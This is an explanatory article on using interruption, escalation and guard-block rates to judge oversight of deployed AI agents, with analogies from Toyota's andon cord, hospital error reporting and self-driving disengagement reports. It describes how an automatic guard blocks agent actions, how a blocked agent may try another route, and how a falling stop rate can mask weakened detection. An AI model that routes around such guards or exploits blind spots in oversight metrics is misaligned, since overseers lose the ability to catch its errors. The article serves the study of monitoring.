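# Interruption and Escalation Rates as Health Signals for Deployed AI Agents

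## What is counted, and what a rate can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can run code, edit files, fill in web forms or send messages on someone's behalf, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. The term has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI stresses independent completion of a task, while Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stresses a model's control over its own process and tools. For counting, tool use is what matters, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions between people and agents, uses that simpler test.

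An AI agent may stop before finishing a job because it refuses, asks a question or passes a decision to a person, or because an automatic check or a person stops it. All of these events are stop signals. Software already logs many of them, so an organisation can count them with little extra work. It might treat the count as a sign of health, because if something still stops the agent now and then, someone is presumably still checking. The andon cord in car factories, which a worker pulls to call for help, is an older version of this idea.

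Suppose a traveller asks an agent to get her money back for a cancelled flight. The agent searches her mail for the booking, opens the airline's website and reads the refund rules. Each of these steps is an action. The agent then stops to ask whether she would accept a voucher. Everything from her message to that question is one turn. Her reply that she wants cash opens a second turn. The agent fills in the refund form and tries to submit it, and the product shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. She sees an old bank account number, rejects the prompt and types the right number. In the third turn, the agent corrects the form, submits it and saves the confirmation. The whole exchange is a session, with three turns, eight actions and two stop signals.

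### Who starts the stop

The voucher question was an agent-started stop. These stops include refusals, in which the agent declines a task or a step; clarifying questions; and escalations, in which it hands a decision or the whole task to a person. Most are routine. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code, its coding agent, stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing credentials or access (12%). Seeking approval before an action, the reason closest to a safety stop, accounted for 11%.

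In customer service, escalation is already a standard product metric. AWS's *AI agent metrics*, the documentation for Amazon's contact-centre software, defines "AI Handoff Rate" as the percentage of customer contacts handled by AI agents that went on to a human agent or other additional support. A handoff counts the same whether the agent recognised its limits or the customer demanded a human.

A guard is an automatic check that allows, blocks or escalates each action an agent proposes. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for Claude Code describes one. In "auto mode", a second model reviews shell commands, network requests and other actions with wider effects before they run. By default, it blocks actions such as production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. The agent receives a reason for the block and may try another route, so a block does not necessarily end the turn.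 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the person gets permission prompts again. If the agent is running unattended and cannot prompt anyone, it skips the blocked action and keeps working. The same series of blocks can therefore lead to an escalation on a developer's laptop but only log entries on a server.

People stop agents either by rejecting a permission prompt before an action happens or by interrupting while the agent is working. An interruption does not always mean the agent made an error. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone, and another 7% because the user wanted to take the next step personally.

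These kinds of stop need separate counts, because a change of settings moves events from one to another. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the person answers a prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network access. Auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, gives most of that reviewing to the guard and also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A team that switches from Manual to Auto should expect fewer rejected prompts, more guard blocks and probably fewer questions. The total could rise or fall, and none of these changes would show that anyone had become more or less careful. The logs make separate counts possible because, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code records each permission decision as an acceptance or a rejection, together with its source, such as a configuration rule, a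 user's rejection or a user's abort.

### What the count is divided by

The traveller's session had two stop signals. That is 2 per session, 67% of turns or 25% of actions, and all three rates are correct. The spread between such rates is much wider in real data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, 229,000 user prompts and 2 million actions, drawn from the logs of open-source developers working with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. If each prompt opens one turn, that is about 10,300 interruptions, or 57 per hundred sessions, or about one per 200 actions.

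The definition of the event matters just as much. In a further 45.7% of turns, users pushed back without interrupting, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify turns this way. Counting pushback together with interruptions gives a rate of about 50%, eleven times the rate for interruptions alone, for the same developers doing the same work.

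Two formulas for the rate of human intervention have made their way into surveys of the field. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, gives both, and Lassiter and Bent repeat them in a list of safety metrics:

- Intervention rate = (1/N) Σ hᵢ
- Interventions per step = Σ Hᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

N is the number of tasks and Tᵢ is the number of steps the agent took in task i. Xu does not define hᵢ or Hᵢ, but presumably hᵢ is 1 if a person intervened at all in task i and 0 otherwise, and Hᵢ is the number of interventions in that task. If three tasks take 10, 20 and 70 steps and have 0, 1 and 4 interventions, the intervention rate is 2/3, or 67%, and interventions per step are 5/100, or 5%.

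The share of tasks with at least one intervention rises with task length, even if nothing else changes. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an intervention, a 10-step task has a 10% chance of at least one and a 100-step task has a 63% chance. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found no human intervention in 58% of the code changes that GitHub's agent proposed, which leaves 42% with at least one. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on how people and agents divide work, cites an OpenAI report in which more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had at least one intervention. The tasks behind these two figures were not matched by length, so the gap between them is not evidence that one group of users watched more closely than the other.

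Interventions per step have the opposite weakness. An agent that breaks the same work into twice as many small steps halves its rate.

The choice of denominator can change how far apart two intervention rates appear. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study from the financial software firm Zafin, reports an average of 3 human interventions per request on one codebase and 2.6 on another. Requests took an average of 6.7 work cycles on the first codebase and 9.4 on the second, so people intervened about 0.45 times per cycle on the first and 0.28 times on the second. The first codebase's rate was therefore only slightly higher per request but about 60% higher per cycle. Across all requests, the average was 2.9 interventions and the median was 2, which suggests that a minority of difficult requests raised the average.

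Some researchers measure how much people did instead of how often they stepped in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) counts an unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, and separates "frequency" (interventions divided by all actions) from "intensity" (human steps divided by agent steps). If someone takes over once for 20 steps in a task where the agent takes 100, the frequency is under 1% and the intensity is 20%. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of people and agents, uses "human intervention rate" to mean the human share of all steps, which would be 17% in this example. It classes the rate as a cost measure and warns that a higher value isn't necessarily better. In robotics, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) averages the fraction of time steps during which an intervention is active, such as a stop or a request for help, so one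 long halt counts as much as several short ones with the same total length. It also asks researchers to publish the specification and calibration data of the detector that triggers interventions, because the rate depends heavily on the detector's threshold.

None of these measures counts interventions that should have happened but did not. Xu describes the rate as how often a supervisor "must step in", but a log records only the times a supervisor did step in.

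### One rate, several causes

A little algebra shows what that omission costs. Call the signal rate r, the share of turns with at least one stop signal. Let p be the share of turns that contain a real problem, meaning something for which a fully informed person would want the agent stopped. Let s be the detection rate, the share of those problem turns in which a stop signal occurs, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of the remaining turns in which one occurs anyway. Every turn either has a problem or does not, so

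r = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The share of turns with a missed problem, p·(1 − s), is the quantity that matters for safety, and it does not appear in r.

Suppose 5% of turns have a real problem, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Out of 10,000 turns, 500 have a problem. Stop signals catch 400 of these and miss 100. The other 9,500 turns produce 190 false alarms. That makes 590 signals, a rate of 5.9%, and 1% of turns have a missed problem. Some months later, the signal rate has dropped by a third. The table gives three explanations, each of which changes a single quantity.

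| Per 10,000 turns | Problems | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Signal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 400 | 100 | 190 | 5.90% |
| Problems halve (p = 2.5%) | 250 | 200 | 50 | 195 | 3.95% |
| Detection falls (s = 0.41) | 500 | 205 | 295 | 190 | 3.95% |
| False alarms vanish (f = 0) | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 4.00% |

If the agent improves so that problems halve, missed problems also halve, to 0.5% of turns. If oversight decays so that detection falls to 0.41, missed problems nearly triple, to 2.95%. Both changes produce the same signal rate, 3.95%, so nobody could distinguish them using the rate alone. Eliminating false alarms would produce almost the same rate with no change in safety.

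Reading the 395 stops also would not show whether problems had halved or detection had fallen. If problems halved, 200 of the stops (51%) concern a real problem, and if detection fell, 205 (52%) do, a difference too small for any realistic review to detect. The evidence is in the 9,605 turns that nobody stopped, which contain 50 missed problems in the first case and 295 in the second.

The rate is also a poor measure of detection, and it gets worse as agents improve and problems become rarer. When problems occur in 5% of turns, a fall of ten percentage points in the detection rate lowers r by only half a percentage point. When problems occur in 0.5% of turns, r is 2.39%, and most of the signals are false alarms. If detection stopped altogether, r would fall only to 1.99%, a drop that could look like noise on a dashboard.

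The identity holds for any unit, whether turns, actions or sessions, as long as all four quantities use the same one. It also holds for each kind of stop signal separately, with its own s and f, but adding the separate rates can overstate the total, since one turn can contain both a guard's block and an interruption. Coincidences also count as detection. A user who interrupts because the agent is slow, while it happens to be deleting the wrong files, raises s without having noticed the deletion.

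An operator who wants to learn about oversight from such a rate has one equation with three unknowns, and so needs independent estimates of two of them. Operators can measure the detection rate directly with seeded tests, which plant a known, harmless problem in the work. In an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers, described by the software developer Simon Willison, only 13.6% of people refused a planted dangerous command, while the guard would have blocked 89% of these commands.

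In practice, people often read a falling rate as good news without such data. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent has gone astray and steers it back. A live trial compared engineers with and without the system over the same period. Interventions per session were 4.2% lower with it, which the paper interprets as a sign that the agent needed less human correction. That reading is plausible, because a shift in the type of work is unlikely to explain a difference between concurrent groups, and the share of failed tool calls was also lower, at 5.07% compared with 5.29%, which suggests fewer problems. But engineers who see an agent correct itself may also watch it less closely, and a lower detection rate would also reduce interventions per session.

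## Andon pulls and line stops in car factories

Car factories have counted stop signals for far longer than software companies. In a well-known story from Toyota, the count fell by 30% and management treated the drop as a problem. Most of the published numbers come from journalists, consultants and Toyota's own publicity, and they do not all measure the same thing.

### From the loom to the cord

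The idea comes from weaving. In 1896 the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the car maker, built a power loom that stopped when a thread broke. An ordinary loom would keep making bad cloth until someone noticed. One person could look after several of Toyoda's 1924 looms, because each stopped itself when certain things went wrong. Mark Graban, a consultant and author, tells this history in *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* on Lean Blog. Toyota uses the name jidoka for the principle that a process should detect a fault and stop rather than keep producing defects.

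Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind much of Toyota's production system, applied the principle to car manufacturing. Miller, in *Gemba Keiei Chapter 22*, summarises Ohno's reasoning that machines should stop themselves and that, where a sensor is impractical, the worker should be able to stop the line by hand. The first andon (the word means "lantern") was probably a light on an engine machining line in the 1950s, and it seems to have had a button rather than a cord. A worker who expected to run over the allotted time pushed the button, which turned on a yellow light. If the team had not caught up by a set point, the light turned red and the line stopped.

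Ford used a stop cord before Toyota did. A 1931 book that Graban cites describes workers at Ford's River Rouge complex stopping a conveyor by pulling an overhead cord, which also lit a numbered lamp in a control room. If the stoppage lasted more than two minutes, the control room sent a mechanic, and an operator recorded where the stoppage happened and how long it lasted. Every pull in Ford's system stopped the conveyor, whereas Toyota's system separates pulling the cord from stopping the line.

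### What happens after a pull

Suppose a worker on a Toyota assembly line cannot get a bolt to sit properly. She pulls the cord above her station. An alarm sounds, a yellow light comes on, and her station's number lights up on a large board. The line keeps moving while her team leader, a worker with extra training in solving problems, comes over to help.

The leader has until the car reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one work cycle, to fix or contain the problem. This is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to the handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier that Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* draws on. If the leader succeeds, they pull the cord again to cancel the stop. Otherwise the line halts at the fixed position.

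The delay gives the leader a chance to avoid the stop, and it means that if the line does halt, everyone on it is between tasks. Toyota's 1992 booklet, which Graban quotes in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, explains that stopping at a fixed position keeps the stations in step. Halting people halfway through a task could cause new mistakes. Another drawback of stopping is that the stations then have to get back into rhythm, as a queue of cars does when a traffic light turns green.

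Even then, the rest of the factory carries on for a while. The assembly line is a chain of segments with small buffers of part-built cars between them. According to Liker and Meier, these buffers total no more than about 10 minutes of work. If one segment stops, the next can draw on the buffer, so a short stop doesn't spread to other segments.

Miller, in *Ask Gemba*, advises factories to set clear rules for which problems, such as a safety hazard or an obvious defect, justify stopping the line immediately instead of after the usual delay.

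Pulls and line stops are different counts, but popular accounts often treat them as the same. Willis (2015), in *The Andon Cord*, writes that the pull itself stopped the line, but Toyota's Kentucky plant described the andon on its website as an alert system, not a line stop.

Pulls and stops are different health signals. The number of pulls depends on how much trouble workers run into and how readily they call for help. The number of stops also depends on how fast the team leader arrives and how hard the problem is to fix. If a plant has 5,000 pulls a day and 1% end in a stop, it has 50 stops. If the team leaders become slower and 2% of pulls end in a stop, stops double to 100, even though neither the workers' vigilance nor the number of problems has changed. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a pull is an escalation. A pull that a leader resolves in seconds is like a question that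 a user answers without the task being at risk.

### How often workers pull

The most quoted number comes from a February 2007 BBC report, *The triumph of lean production*. Schifferes (2007) wrote that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, but gave no source.

Toyota's own publicity gave a much higher figure. *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, by Miller, cites the Kentucky plant's virtual tour, which reported 5,000 pulls a day while the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day. Miller's *Ask Gemba* gives a third figure for Georgetown, 8,000 pulls on a typical day with about 3,000 employees.

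To put these numbers on a common scale, the table assumes a five-day week and 2,000 vehicles a day throughout. That output fits the annual capacity of 500,000 vehicles that Industry Today's *Power to the People* reported when the plant had been running for 15 years.

| Georgetown figure | Pulls per week | Pulls per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 a week (Schifferes) | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 a day (virtual tour, via Miller) | 25,000 | 2.5 |
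| 8,000 a day (Miller) | 40,000 | 4.0 |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, for the same plant. The three accounts don't show which is right, but all three figures could have come from real records. They may belong to different years, or the BBC's may cover only one line or department. The BBC's figure may also be a count of line stops, since Schifferes, too, describes a pull as stopping the line. If so, and if the virtual tour's figure was correct for the same period, about 8% of pulls led to a stop. This is a guess, but it would fit the claim that team leaders resolve most problems in time.

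A visitor's impression supports the higher figures. In *How and Where Should I Start Using Andons?*, Michael Ballé, who writes about lean production (the general name for methods modelled on Toyota's), describes standing on a Toyota line. An andon alarm was always sounding somewhere, and any one segment was likely to have at least one pull an hour. If Georgetown ran two eight-hour shifts, 5,000 pulls a day would mean one about every 12 seconds across the plant, and the BBC's figure would mean one about every two and a half minutes. This is only a rough check, because Ballé does not name the plant he visited.

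The workers he saw pull the andon were signalling that they had fallen behind in their work cycle, not reporting defects, and the team leader took over a small part of the job until they caught up. He saw real doubt about the quality of a part only once. Georgetown's virtual tour also listed falling behind as a reason to pull, along with parts problems, quality problems and any other need for help.

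A Toyota worker is therefore supposed to pull the andon cord for any departure from the standard way of working, however small. By that definition, problems are very common, false alarms are rare, and the pull rate is a poor measure of defects. Two plants could produce equally good cars but have quite different pull rates because one gives its workers less time for each job. The reasons for the pulls matter as much as their number, as with Claude Code's stops.

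Line-stop rates are not meaningful for some kinds of work. A speaker in *The Birth of Lean* (Shimokawa and Fujimoto, 2009), a collection of talks and interviews with people who shaped Toyota's methods, points out that workers cannot stop the line or even vary its speed during painting. A manager therefore could not use a low count in a paint shop to judge whether the painters were willing to speak up.

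### Two pulls a week at Dearborn

The BBC report compared Georgetown's 2,000 pulls a week with two a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Schifferes blamed Ford's low number on "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers".

He gave no output figure for Dearborn, so the two plants' rates per vehicle can't be compared exactly. That hardly matters here, because even if Dearborn had built only a tenth as many vehicles as Georgetown, Georgetown's rate would still have been 100 times higher. The new Ford plant is very unlikely to have had so few problems.

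Here the pull rate alone is informative, provided you know roughly how common problems are. Suppose Dearborn built 5,000 trucks a week and one in a hundred had a problem worth a call, or 50 a week. Even if both of the week's pulls were for real problems, workers would have used the cord in only 4% of the cases where they should have. The output and problem rate here are invented, but any plausible values lead to much the same conclusion, that the cord was not working as a way of reporting problems.

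Workers may still have noticed the problems. In traditional mass production, they let a faulty car continue down the line, and a repair area at the end fixes it. *The Machine That Changed the World*, a 1990 book on Toyota's methods, explains that head office judged plant managers on output and on quality after repairs, so a misaligned part was acceptable but a stopped line was not (abridged reprint, Kaizen Institute, 2015). In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?*, a former Ford coach in lean methods tells Graban that this attitude survived at his own plant alongside all the new tools. Dearborn's two pulls a week are therefore strong evidence of how workers used the cord, but much weaker evidence of the quality of the trucks that left the factory.

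Jeffrey Liker, a professor emeritus at the University of Michigan who has written several books on Toyota, thinks "mistrust" is too simple an explanation. He visited Dearborn around the time it opened and told Graban the story in Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024).

By his account, the plant's managers had tried hard to do it properly. They worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and, on their advice, created the role of team leader for proven workers whom their colleagues respected. In a typical Toyota group, a supervisor has four team leaders and 20 to 25 workers. The leaders rotate, so that each day two work on the line and two are free to answer calls. Dearborn brought in its supervisors and team leaders months earlier than usual to allow time for training.

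Ford's finance staff asked why they were paying for extra people, the team leaders, at Dearborn. Another Ford plant, Kentucky Truck, built the same F-Series trucks without them. Finance decided to compare the two plants on output, quality and productivity. If Dearborn did not do better, Ford would drop the team leader role.

Then, weeks before the launch, Ford laid off workers elsewhere in the Rouge complex, where the Dearborn plant stands. Under the union's seniority system, known as "bumping and bidding", a worker with more years of service could take the job of someone with fewer. Hundreds of people from the other plants displaced the ones Dearborn had trained, and the plant lost eight to ten months of preparation. The launch went badly, and the plant manager and the head of the site were soon gone. Kentucky Truck performed better, and Ford concluded that having team leaders doesn't work.

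The comparison could not support that lesson because it could not isolate the effect of team leaders. One plant was established, while the other was new and had just lost most of its trained workforce. Liker believes the original plan would have made Dearborn more like a Toyota plant, but he says he can't prove it. He was also speaking from memory many years later, and he gives no pull counts to show how often the first, trained workforce would have used the cord.

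It is unclear what has happened at Ford since. Most of the former employees Graban asked said the culture improved under Alan Mulally, chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and then slipped back. But he noticed that nearly all of them had left between 2003 and 2008, so they were describing most of that period from outside.

### The person who answers

Dearborn's managers understood that an andon cord is of little use unless someone responds when it is pulled. The other evidence from factories supports this view, though most of it is experienced people's accounts of what they have seen.

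In most of the companies Ballé has watched install an andon, requests from the shop floor soon overwhelm the local managers, responses get slower, and the workers give up and stop pulling (Ballé, 2017, *Will a real andon system bring the factory to a full stop?*). On a chart, the falling pull rate would look like steady improvement after a burst of early problems, even though the system had failed.

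Response times would reveal the failure early, because they lengthen before pulls become rare. *Ask Gemba* suggests that, in a healthy response on a line with a 60-second cycle, the team leader might arrive within seconds, the supervisor within a minute, an engineer or area manager within five minutes and the plant manager within ten. A factory that logs the time of each pull and each arrival can check whether it meets such a schedule.

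Takehiko Harada, whose book recounts Ohno's teaching at Toyota, warned against giving team leaders other work to do when no andon light is flashing. A leader who is busy with someone else's production job arrives late, the worker who called falls further behind, and one problem turns into several. Harada wanted leaders to use quiet periods to find out why earlier calls had happened. Ohno's standing instruction to support staff was to start moving once the andon flashed.

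Understaffing can undo the arrangement without anyone deciding to abolish it. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message*, Graban quotes a 2019 review by an employee at a West Virginia plant of Hino, a truck maker that Toyota then controlled. The employee wrote that team leaders there were normally covering a station and were "not really available to lead their team". Graban cautions that anonymous reviews cannot establish how a plant operates. The same problem occurs outside factories. For instance, Graban saw a hospital "stop the line" scheme that sent its calls to an email inbox.

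Fear also keeps workers from pulling the cord. Fujio Cho, the first president of the Georgetown plant, told Liker that his biggest surprise in America was that workers were afraid to pull it. He went to the shop floor every day to tell them they would not get into trouble. Graban thinks the workers' caution was reasonable. Pulling the cord has an immediate downside for the worker, whose station number lights up for everyone to see. The harm from staying silent comes later and usually falls on somebody else. Leaders can reduce workers' fear by arriving promptly and without irritation, but they reinforce it if they scold.

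How readily workers stop the line changes over time, even at Toyota. On a tour of the Georgetown plant, a Toyota retiree told Graban that pressure not to stop the line grew after American managers took over from the Japanese. Liker finds that remark hard to judge without knowing which years the retiree meant, but he describes a similar pattern. Japanese trainers went home, rival companies hired away the managers they had trained, and the culture declined until Toyota made a new effort to restore it. Toyota's British plant keeps a chart of such declines and recoveries. A base rate from one good year at a plant may therefore be a poor standard for the same plant a few years later.

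### When the count falls

The story of the 30% fall comes from *Toyota Kata*, a book by the management researcher Mike Rother, and has spread through retellings. In Willis's version, the average number of pulls per shift at a Toyota plant fell from 1,000 to 700. Toyota's chief executive called a meeting of all the staff about the fall, which most Western companies would have celebrated, and offered two explanations. Either people were getting lazy and letting more defects through, or the plant was not working to its full potential, because it had enough staff to handle 1,000 pulls a shift and should have had that many.

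The first explanation is a fall in the detection rate. The second presumably means that problems had become rarer and team leaders had time to spare. These two possibilities produced identical signal rates in the earlier table of 10,000 agent turns. The chief executive did not claim to know which was true, but he wanted the rate back up in either case because at Toyota a pull is also an opportunity to improve the work.

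After problems have become rarer, a plant can legitimately get back to 1,000 pulls by making the process less forgiving. Miller explains that extra stock between work stations hides problems, and that removing it exposes them. A plant that has solved its old problems can cut its stock, and smaller problems will then start to interrupt the work. Workers can also raise the count dishonestly by pulling the cord when nothing is wrong, and a target for the number of pulls rewards both methods equally.

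The story is weak evidence. Willis does not name the plant or the year, or say how many cars the plant was building or what management found when it looked into the fall. If output had also fallen by 30%, the number of pulls per car would not have changed, and neither explanation would be needed. The story is a good illustration of how to think about a falling count, but it cannot show that the fall was a bad sign.

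Ohno wrote in his book that a production line that never stops "is either excellent or terrible" (quoted by Jagger in *Taiichi Ohno's workplace management*). He argued that stopping the line causes a great loss, which forces managers to think about how to prevent the next stop. At Toyota's Motomachi factory, he told workers to shut the machines off if they felt tired, so that their supervisors would have to find ways to make the work less tiring.

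*The Machine That Changed the World* describes the result of that sequence. When Ohno first gave workers the cord, the line stopped all the time. As the teams learned to trace problems to their causes, errors fell dramatically, and by the time the book appeared, the line "practically never" stopped. This is consistent with the story of a management that wanted 1,000 pulls a shift, because a pull does not always stop the line. If workers call early and team leaders respond quickly, a plant can have thousands of pulls a day and hardly any stops. A plant whose workers never call will also have hardly any stops, so distinguishing Ohno's excellent line from his terrible one requires the record of pulls.

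A fall in the number of stops is easier to interpret when machines stop automatically. Ballé describes an electronics company whose machines were set to stop only after about ten faulty components in a row. The chief executive wanted better quality, so the head of lean methods proposed stopping at every defect. The maintenance staff said this would bring the plant to a standstill. He had three machines reprogrammed to stop at every defect and had the maintenance staff spend a week fixing whatever caused the stops. By the end of the week, the machines ran at their normal pace under the stricter rule. The team moved on to the next three and eventually covered the whole hall.

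Ballé says that quality improved spectacularly and that the machines spent more time running, though he gives no figures. The case is persuasive because the machines' rule for stopping did not loosen, so as long as their sensors kept working, fewer stops had to mean fewer faults. Human workers' threshold for stopping can shift without anyone noticing if they get tired, lose patience with slow managers or decide that a fault is too small to mention. An AI agent's threshold can also shift unnoticed when its developers retrain it.

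Factories also inspect finished cars to find defects that cord pulls missed. Toyota checks a sample of vehicles at the end of the line as a customer would, and Liker says that several badly installed brake systems would get the attention of the company's president. Other car makers track the "direct run rate", the share of vehicles that need no repairs at the end of assembly. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of Stellantis, told analysts that this rate was not good at the company's Sterling Heights plant in Michigan.

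Comparing such figures with pull rates, across many plants or over several years at one plant, would test whether more pulls go with better cars. The accounts of Georgetown, Dearborn and the fall to 700 report pulls but not defects, and Ford's comparison of quality at its two truck plants did not include pull counts.

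## Hospital incident reports and self-driving disengagements

Unlike the car factories, hospitals have counts of reported errors that researchers can compare with other measures of care, such as death rates. California's self-driving car tests are useful because companies had to report disengagements, one kind of stop signal, every year, and journalists used the published figures to rank the companies.

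### Drug errors in eight hospital units

In the early 1990s, a Harvard team counted drug errors in hospitals by visiting units to ask staff about errors and searching patients' records for signs of them. Amy Edmondson, a researcher on the team, measured how well each unit worked together and expected the better-run units to have fewer errors. Instead, detected error rates across eight units were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper of the same name.

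Edmondson's explanation was that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake felt like a naughty two-year-old afterwards. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson stressed that these differences were between small groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, and could occur within a single hospital.

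A unit that makes fewer errors can have a higher count of known errors. In an invented example, a punitive unit makes 40 errors in a year and 30% of them become known, for a count of 12. An open unit makes half as many errors, 20, but 90% become known, so its count is 18, or 50% higher.

However, with only eight units, a correlation has to be about 0.7 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual test, and one unusual unit can change it a lot. The better-run units may also have had sicker patients, who need more drugs, which gives staff more chances to make an error. The study is good evidence that a high count need not mean bad care, but it could not show that the open units were safer, because nobody knew how many errors had gone undetected.

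### Reporting rates and deaths in England

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) studied the question on a far larger scale. Since 2003 the National Health Service in England had collected staff reports of "patient safety incidents", events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Acute hospitals filed 5.9 million of these reports in about ten years, and 70% of the incidents caused no harm. The hospital regulator already used reporting rates in its assessments, although it was unclear whether a high rate was a good or a bad sign.

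The main comparison covered 399,751 reports from 2011 across 148 hospital trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals. The median trust had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. Howell and colleagues compared each trust's reporting rate with a mortality index, the number of deaths up to 30 days after discharge divided by the number expected from the patients' ages and illnesses. The rank correlation was −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the correlation with patients' ratings of their care was 0.09. Both were too small to distinguish from zero.

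With 148 trusts, the true correlation between reporting rate and mortality is unlikely to be stronger than about 0.17 in either direction, so a trust's reporting rate barely helps predict its mortality. Hutchinson and colleagues had earlier found no link between reporting rates and poor outcomes, which they attributed to how few reports hospitals were filing at the time. Howell and colleagues have since found the same with far more reports, which weakens that explanation.

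The result is much weaker evidence about whether reporting makes hospitals safer. Most incidents cause no harm, and most people who die in hospital die of their illness, so a hospital could prevent many errors without visibly changing its mortality index.

Trusts that reported more deaths from incidents did have slightly higher mortality, with a correlation of 0.16 and borderline statistical significance. This may be because staff have less choice about reporting a death than a near miss, so the count of deaths depends less on candour.

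A national staff survey supports Edmondson's explanation. Reporting rates were higher in trusts whose staff said the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20). They were lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month had no significant relation to the reporting rate (0.09). All these correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for about 7% of the variation between trusts. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

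### An andon cord for a hospital

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle copied Toyota's system. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* recounts that its chief executive, Gary Kaplan, wanted all staff to be able to "stop the line". Cathie Furman, later the hospital's senior vice president for quality, recalled colleagues' fear that "we would never get the line started again". Kaplan insisted, and asked his executives to promise to drop what they were doing and respond to the calls themselves. The hospital named the calls Patient Safety Alerts. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) reported that they were compulsory. Anyone who saw a dangerous situation had to report it immediately, and an investigation followed.

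The hospital recorded its 50,000th alert in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. By the end of that year it averaged a record 879 alerts, apparently per month, which is about 10,500 a year or 29 a day. The rate must have risen, because the system was already running in May 2009 and so the first 50,000 alerts averaged at most about 9,400 a year.

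The feared paralysis evidently did not happen. Many alerts presumably halted nothing, like most cord pulls at Toyota, because staff could file them by phone or online about harm that had not yet occurred. Management wanted even more alerts and promoted a goal of 1,000 a month at meetings and on the intranet. The rising count shows that staff were willing to use the system, unlike the workers at Ford's Dearborn plant. But it is not evidence that patients were safer, because the figures omit the number of patients and the harm they suffered.

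### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to file a yearly report of every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because of a detected failure of the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". The count therefore included both escalations by the car and interruptions by the driver. In one study reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), drivers started 80% of the disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution.

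The table shows some of the reported rates. The 2018 figure comes from an announcement by Waymo (2019). The figures for Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, come from Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*. The rest come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a tally of the state's data by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

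| Company | Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2018 | 11,017 |
| Cruise | 2020 | about 28,500 |
| Cruise | 2021 | about 41,700 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 60,682 |

In 2019 Waymo announced that its disengagement rate had halved. A year later it wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements give a meaningful signal of whether a car is ready for commercial use, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen by 134% in 2019.

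### Why the companies' rates were hard to compare

The legal definition left a lot to each company's judgement. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing self-driving data with the public, points out that the rule did not define "immediate" control or "safe operation". According to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, companies tell their test drivers to take over if they have any concern, and often nothing is wrong when they do. Companies also differed in which takeovers they classified as disengagements. Two identical cars could have very different disengagement rates if one had a more cautious driver or a stricter employer.

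Disengagement rates also depend on where the cars are tested. Waymo's rate worsened in 2021, when it did much more of its testing in San Francisco. Analysts quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles suspected that the city's dense traffic and many cyclists and pedestrians were the cause. A company that stayed on quiet suburban streets would have avoided this even if its cars were no better.

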